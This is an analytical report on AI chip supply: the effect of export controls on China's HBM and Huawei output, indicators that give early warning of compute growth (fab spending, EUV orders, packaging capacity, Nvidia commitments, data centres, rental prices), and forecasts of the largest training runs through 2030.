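China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best evidence that the export controls work. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 12% of world sales.

Those chips would not all have added to world supply, because HBM is scarce everywhere. They would have needed 640 million gigabytes, enough for 2.2 million B300s, or 5.6 million H100e. The comparison is inexact because the Ascend chips use an older generation of memory. But the HBM controls probably did more to move computing power out of China than to reduce the world's total.

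The opposing argument is that the controls have made Chinese companies invest in replacements. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost none in 2022. In October 2026 ASML's finance chief said that the Match Act would push China to build its own tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. He had a reason to say this, because ASML would lose sales under that law. The controls can also explain only part of the investment, because China had set out to build its own chip industry years earlier, in its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015.

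Huawei plans to get around the lack of EUV by stacking two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. It already uses this in a phone chip, but the first Ascend with stacked logic is not due until 2030. Large dies make heat and yield harder to manage. At the defect density in the earlier example, if 800 mm² dies were stacked without being tested first, both dies would work in only about 1% of stacks.

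Epoch AI's forecasts imply that Chinese production will matter more after 2028, though mostly within China. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario, it would make 12 to 18 million in 2030. This assumes that China can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by then, but the highest estimate Epoch AI cites is 1.4 million.

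Even the optimistic estimate of China's output is only 3% to 5% of world sales in 2030 if growth in world sales slows to 1.7× a year after 2027, and about 1% if they keep growing 2.5× a year. An extra 4% equals about two weeks of world growth at 2.5× a year.

It would have a much larger effect on Chinese training runs. Suppose China had 20 million H100e of domestic chips in operation and one developer used 8% of them, the leading developer's share in Dean's forecast, for a six-month run. The run would reach about 10²⁸ FLOP, one-fiftieth of what the largest run would use in mid-2030 if training compute grew 4× a year from Grok 4. If the government gave one developer half of the chips, the run could reach 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about an eighth of that mid-2030 figure. The controls can therefore keep Chinese runs well below the largest elsewhere even while China develops a substantial chip industry.

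Huawei's output in 2027 will be the first good test of the memory controls, because the stockpile of foreign HBM will be gone. If output falls below 0.88 million H100e, the controls are still limiting production. If it rises well above that and teardowns find Chinese HBM in the new chips, domestic suppliers are beginning to replace the foreign ones. For that to happen, CXMT would need yields well above 30% and production close to the 55,000 HBM wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for the end of 2027.

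Later evidence would include a documented training run above 10²⁶ FLOP on Ascend chips, or a complete Chinese EUV machine exposing wafers in a factory before 2030. Large exports of Ascend chips would be the clearest sign that China was adding to the supply in other countries, but they are unlikely while Huawei can't meet demand at home.

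## Which supply indicators give early warning

Outsiders can see the orders, factories and data centres needed for a large training run before they learn about the run itself. They often learn about it long after it has finished, and the developer may never publish how much compute it used. Some of these indicators give years of notice, but the earliest are also the least certain.

### From a wafer to a model

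Suppose TSMC starts work in mid-January 2027 on a logic wafer for an accelerator.

| Event | Time since previous event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC starts the wafer | | Mid-January 2027 |
| The designer ships the accelerator | 16 weeks | Early May 2027 |
| The accelerator starts work in a data centre | 3 months | Early August 2027 |
| A training run that uses it ends | 5 months | Early January 2028 |
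| The developer releases the model | 1–3 months | Early 2028 |

The 16 weeks may be too short. Epoch AI's ten-week lag for logic begins only when the finished wafer leaves the factory. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. That leaves about six weeks to make the wafer, which takes hundreds of steps. If making the wafer takes three months instead, the accelerator ships in late June and the run ends in late February 2028. However, the earlier estimate of about three months from blank wafer to packaged chip on TSMC's older processes suggests that 16 weeks is long enough.

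A training run that ends in 2027 will use chips from wafers that TSMC started by about January of that year, unless the developer adds chips partway through. Chipmakers' decisions in 2027 will mostly affect runs from 2028 onwards.

The next table ranks the indicators by how long before the end of a training run they usually change. The ranking is based on the chain above and on typical times for construction, delivery and contracts.

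| Indicator | Lead | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Start of construction on a chip factory | 3–4 years | Mostly |
| Orders for EUV machines | 2.5–3 years | ASML's latest results give no figure |
| TSMC's capital spending | 1.5–3 years | Yes, every quarter |
| HBM supply contracts | 1–3 years | Rarely |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | 1–3 years | Yes, every quarter |
| Shipments of EUV machines | About 1.5 years | Yes |
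| CoWoS capacity in use | About 10 months | Analysts' estimates only |
| Data-centre capacity | 5 months from opening, 2.5 years from the start of construction | Partly |
| GPU rental prices | Almost none | Yes, but the indices disagree |

### Factories, machines and memory contracts

TSMC's capital spending gave good warning of the 2026 wafer shortage. In 2024 the company was still spending less than at its earlier peak, while AI developers planned rapid growth, so an observer could have expected a shortage about two years later. This is only one episode, and the comparison is easier to make in hindsight.

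The latest figure, a 2026 budget of $60–64 billion, is more favourable. Most of the wafers it pays for will arrive in 2027 or later. Equipment prices have also risen, so the opening dates of new factories are a better guide to future supply than the dollar total.

Orders for EUV machines come a year or more before shipments, but they vary a lot from quarter to quarter. ASML booked €5.4 billion of orders in the third quarter of 2025. A year of orders at that rate would equal about half the revenue it expects for 2026. Revenue also includes services, but that quarter's orders still gave little sign of the growth ahead. Shipments are now easier to follow than orders, though they give later warning and some of the machines will make phone chips.

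HBM contracts could show early which designers will have enough memory, but companies rarely publish the quantities. Orders also exaggerate demand during a shortage. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Tom's Hardware that customers hoard chips and double-order when delivery times lengthen. Demand then looks huge until deliveries speed up and customers start cancelling. Sold-out memory in 2026 is therefore strong evidence of a shortage that year but weaker evidence of one in 2028.

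### How well packaging predicted output

CoWoS packaging capacity is the easiest indicator to compare with later sales, because packaging limited accelerator output in 2024 and analysts estimated capacity independently of Nvidia's revenue.

| Year | Growth in year-end CoWoS capacity | Growth in computing power sold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6× | 2.9× to 3.6× | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| 2025 | 1.9× | 2.7× | 1.4 |

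The range for 2024 depends on whether the comparison covers only Nvidia and Google or also the designers that Epoch AI began tracking that year. Packaging growth correctly indicated that sales growth would slow in 2025. Sales of computing power grew faster than packaging in both years, mainly because newer chips provide more computing power per wafer.

Two years of data are too few to establish a reliable rule. Estimates of TSMC's capacity growth in 2026 range from 1.4× to 1.8×. Multiplying these by ratios of sales growth to capacity growth of 1.1 to 1.4 gives sales growth of 1.5× to 2.5×. The relationship may also have weakened once memory and N3 wafers became scarce.

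Forecasts of packaging capacity have a worse record. In June 2025 the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES predicted that TSMC's packaging capacity would grow just 26% in 2026, to 88,000 wafers a month, and that shortages were unlikely. It expected export controls to cut shipments to China sharply while TSMC, Amkor and SJ Semiconductor added capacity.

TrendForce later projected 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about 40% more than DIGITIMES had forecast. Yet TrendForce expected the severe packaging shortage to ease only slightly by 2027. DIGITIMES seems to have underestimated TSMC's expansion, and demand by even more. Lost sales to China did little to relieve the shortage, because other buyers wanted the same components. Predicting a shortage therefore requires a demand forecast as good as the capacity forecast.

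### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia reports how much it has committed to spend on components and manufacturing capacity. The October 2025 figure below comes from financial commentary on Boardroom Alpha, and the later ones come from Tom's Hardware.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

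Nvidia's supply commitments grew almost eightfold in a year, while its quarterly revenue doubled. Much of the difference comes from longer contracts. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* attributes most of the latest $111 billion increase to long-term memory agreements. If Nvidia replaces a one-year contract with a three-year one for the same annual quantity, the commitment under that contract triples but the yearly supply doesn't change.

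The amount of Nvidia's commitments due in the next fiscal year is more useful than the total. Nvidia expects to fulfil $69 billion of them by late January 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028), $92 billion in fiscal 2029 and $26 billion after that.

The $203 billion is consistent with Nvidia's sales forecast. Its revenue should come to $400 billion to $430 billion in fiscal 2027, and it expects 75% growth in fiscal 2028. At its forecast gross margin of 72% to 73%, producing the fiscal 2028 sales would cost about $190 billion to $210 billion. So Nvidia has already committed to buying roughly as much as it needs for its forecast, although some of the purchases may go into stock for later sales.

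Revenue growth of 75% at Nvidia would produce 2.5× growth in computing power only if each dollar bought about 1.43 times as much computing power as before. That is close to the recent rate, but Nvidia plans to raise prices in fiscal 2028. If performance per dollar improves only 1.3×, Nvidia's output of computing power would grow about 2.3×.

Nvidia's year-ahead sales forecast has almost no track record, because the company issued its first one in August 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Nvidia expected 70% growth, compared with the 44% analysts expected, and said demand was growing at 100%. Nvidia (2026) described the forecast as limited by supply, and raised it to 75% three months later, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity.

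Commitments can also mislead because they don't guarantee that customers will buy the finished chips, as the H20 write-down showed. Nvidia now supports some of the demand itself through guarantees with a maximum exposure of $118 billion, including $105 billion in credit support for an Ohio data-centre campus that will serve OpenAI. If lenders become less willing to finance AI companies, Nvidia's sales could fall short of what it has committed to buy.

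A growing stock of unsold chips would be an early sign of weakening demand, but stock can also build up while a company waits for export approval. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. Nvidia likely intended to sell them to Chinese customers once exports were approved, so they were not evidence that demand elsewhere had weakened.

### Data centres under construction

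Data-centre construction is hard to hide. In September 2026, the explorer described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute.

An earlier Epoch AI list, published in June, includes expected opening dates. The totals below cover the roughly 50 sites with dated capacity figures.

| Date | Combined capacity (million H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 3.8 | |
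| End of 2026 | 12.8 | 3.4× |
| 1 January 2028 | 27.4 | 2.1× |

These totals probably overstate growth in 2026, because a list of large new projects leaves out many older sites. They probably understate growth in 2027, because Epoch AI hadn't yet found every site that would open that year. About 40% of the capacity due in 2027 has an expected date of exactly 1 January 2028, which looks like a placeholder. If those projects open a few months later, growth in 2027 falls to 1.7×.

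Colossus 2 offers a small test of such forecasts. In June, Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million H100e in July, and by November it had 1.5 million. The forecast for January 2028 is less encouraging. The largest site is expected to have 3.7 million H100e, but if the record for site capacity doubled every seven months, it would reach about 5.2 million by then.

Electrical capacity is a poorer indicator because chips keep becoming more efficient. The record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3× a year, while the record for computing power has grown 3.3× a year. Tracking only gigawatts would have missed the 1.4× annual improvement in computing power per watt.

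### Rental prices and the compute shortage

GPU rental prices respond quickly to a shortage but reveal little about future supply. These are the latest readings.

| Chip and type of price | Date in 2026 | Price per GPU-hour | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, transactions | Mid-October | $2.74 | $2.74 |
| H100, advertised | Mid-October | $3.53 | $3.53 |
| B200, implied | 28 November | $9.52 | $3.76 |
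| B300, implied | 28 November | $10.85 | $4.29 |

The H100 and Blackwell prices come from two EconoTimes articles, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), respectively. Advertised H100 rental prices are 29% higher than transaction prices, so data that mixes the two could show a sudden price rise that didn't happen. Weekly changes are also noisy. In the last week of November, the B200's price rose 4.7% while the B300's fell 5.7%.

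Prices have risen since January, but reports differ on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143%, 111% and 54% for the same chips. Both cite Ornn data relayed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

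The Russian article may use the wrong baseline for its second set of figures. It gives 9% and 143% as the smallest and largest price increases since January, but Asianet Newsable reports that range for a different Andreessen Horowitz calculation, of how far prices exceeded what normal depreciation would predict.

Rental prices also gave a false signal early in 2026. In Ornn's data, H100 and B200 prices fell about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, which could have suggested that the shortage was ending, but they began to recover in April and May. Epoch AI's figures instead showed rental prices rising by about 30% early in the year.

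Public data should improve now that S&P Global Energy has introduced daily assessments of rental prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible rentals. Consistent definitions will make price changes easier to interpret, but only subscribers can see the full data, and there is no long history to test.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) looked for a shortage by comparing supply and demand directly. It estimated how many tokens per second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce running Kimi K2.6, an open trillion-parameter model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

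Epoch AI modelled how long a system takes to do arithmetic and to move data from memory. When the two overlap, the slower one limits output. In theory, a rack of 72 GB200s could produce about 640,000 tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input. Calibrating the model on 111 real tests reduced the estimate to 400,000.

All the GB200s and GB300s together could generate an estimated 20 billion output tokens a second. The estimate fell to 6 billion with 25,000 input tokens per request and to 500 million with 128,000, because longer requests need more arithmetic and more data from memory. Long coding tasks therefore run into a shortage much sooner than ordinary questions do.

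Epoch AI estimated that software engineers could demand 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. By other measures, token use appeared to be growing about 10× a year, compared with 3.4× for inference capacity.

At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows by a factor of 2.9 each year. For requests with 25,000 input tokens, demand would catch up with the available 6 billion tokens in about five months on the high estimate and about three years on the low one. For the longest requests, demand could already exceed capacity on the high estimate.

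This range is too wide to date a shortage precisely. Token counts mix small and large models, and better methods can lower the cost of a token or create more demand for it. At Epoch AI's later figure of 4.6× annual growth in agentic inference capacity, demand would also catch up more slowly. Epoch AI predicted that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models, but did not forecast GPU rental prices. Rental prices also rose, but for H100s the increase began in early May, before Epoch AI published the analysis on 25 May.

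Rental prices are most useful alongside chip sales data. If sales growth slows while rental prices rise, supply is probably limiting sales. If both fall, buyers have probably run out of money or don't want more chips.

### A forecast for 2027 to 2030

The growth identity turns these indicators into a forecast. If sales stay on trend, designers will have sold about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026, and about 41 million will be in operation. If the leading developer uses 12% of those in operation and puts 20% of its share into one run, that run will have about 1 million H100e. Over five months at 20% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

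This run ends in mid-2027 and is the same size in all three cases because its chips are already in place. It would use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4's training run, which implies growth of 3.2× a year since mid-2025. The starting point is uncertain by at least a factor of two in either direction, and an error would shift all three cases equally.

| Input | Supply keeps pace | Share stops rising | Spending levels off |
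|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in chip sales in 2027, 2028 and 2029 | 2.5×, 2.5×, 2.5× | 2.3×, 2.0×, 1.8× | 2.0×, 1.5×, 1.4× |
| Growth in world compute over the three years | 16× | 10× | 6.7× |
| Developer's share of world compute | 12% to 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Fraction in the largest run | 20% to 40% | 20% | 20% to 13% |
| Utilisation of peak 8-bit speed | 20% to 30% | 20% to 30% | 20% to 30% |
| Run length | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |

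If supply keeps pace, world compute grows 16-fold in three years and the other factors together grow fivefold, so the largest training run grows 16 × 5 = 80-fold. If the developer's share stops rising, only better utilisation makes the largest run grow faster than supply. If spending levels off, the developer keeps more chips for paying customers, which cancels the gain in utilisation.

| Run ending in | Supply keeps pace (FLOP) | Share stops rising (FLOP) | Spending levels off (FLOP) |
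|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Mid-2028 | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Mid-2029 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Mid-2030 | 4.2 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10²⁸ | 3.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Average growth per year | 4.3× | 2.5× | 1.9× |

The middle case best fits the known plans for chip components. The fastest case requires designers to sell about 500 million H100e in 2029, which would use about three-quarters of the world's EUV machines even with better chips and faster machines. It also has one training run using 8% of the world's operating compute, about three times the share in 2027. Growth of 5× a year would need even larger increases in share or utilisation.

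Supply indicators could show which growth case is occurring a year or two before the largest training runs do. In mid-2028, the fastest case has only twice the training compute of the slowest, a difference smaller than the error in many estimates for closed models. Even in mid-2029, the fastest and middle cases differ by less than a factor of three.

### Readings to watch

The table gives approximate thresholds for the three cases. The threshold for commitments assumes performance per dollar improves 1.45× a year and component prices stay the same. The threshold for memory and packaging assumes 1.35× more computing power from each unit of supply.

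Growth above 4× requires the supply of every scarce component to keep up and the leading developer to take a larger share. A shortage of one component can rule it out, so one weak indicator matters more than one strong one.

| Indicator | Training compute grows above 4× a year | Near 2.5× a year | Below 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold in 2028, compared with 2027 | 2.5× or more | About 2× | Below 1.6× |
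| Planned EUV machine output for 2028 | Well above 110 | About 110 | Below 90, with customers delaying orders |
| TSMC's capital spending in 2027 | $90 billion or more | $75–85 billion | No more than in 2026 |
| Growth in HBM and CoWoS supply in 2028 | 1.8× or more | About 1.5× | Below 1.2× |
| Nvidia's commitments for fiscal 2029, as of October 2027 | Above $340 billion | $250–310 billion | Below $225 billion |
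| Largest data centre in January 2028 | 5 million H100e or more | 3–4 million H100e | Below 2.5 million H100e |
| Leading developer's share of world compute | Rising by about a fifth each year | Roughly flat | Flat or falling |
| Rental prices | Stable or falling while chip sales grow 2.5× | Rising while growth in chip sales slows | Falling while growth in chip sales slows |
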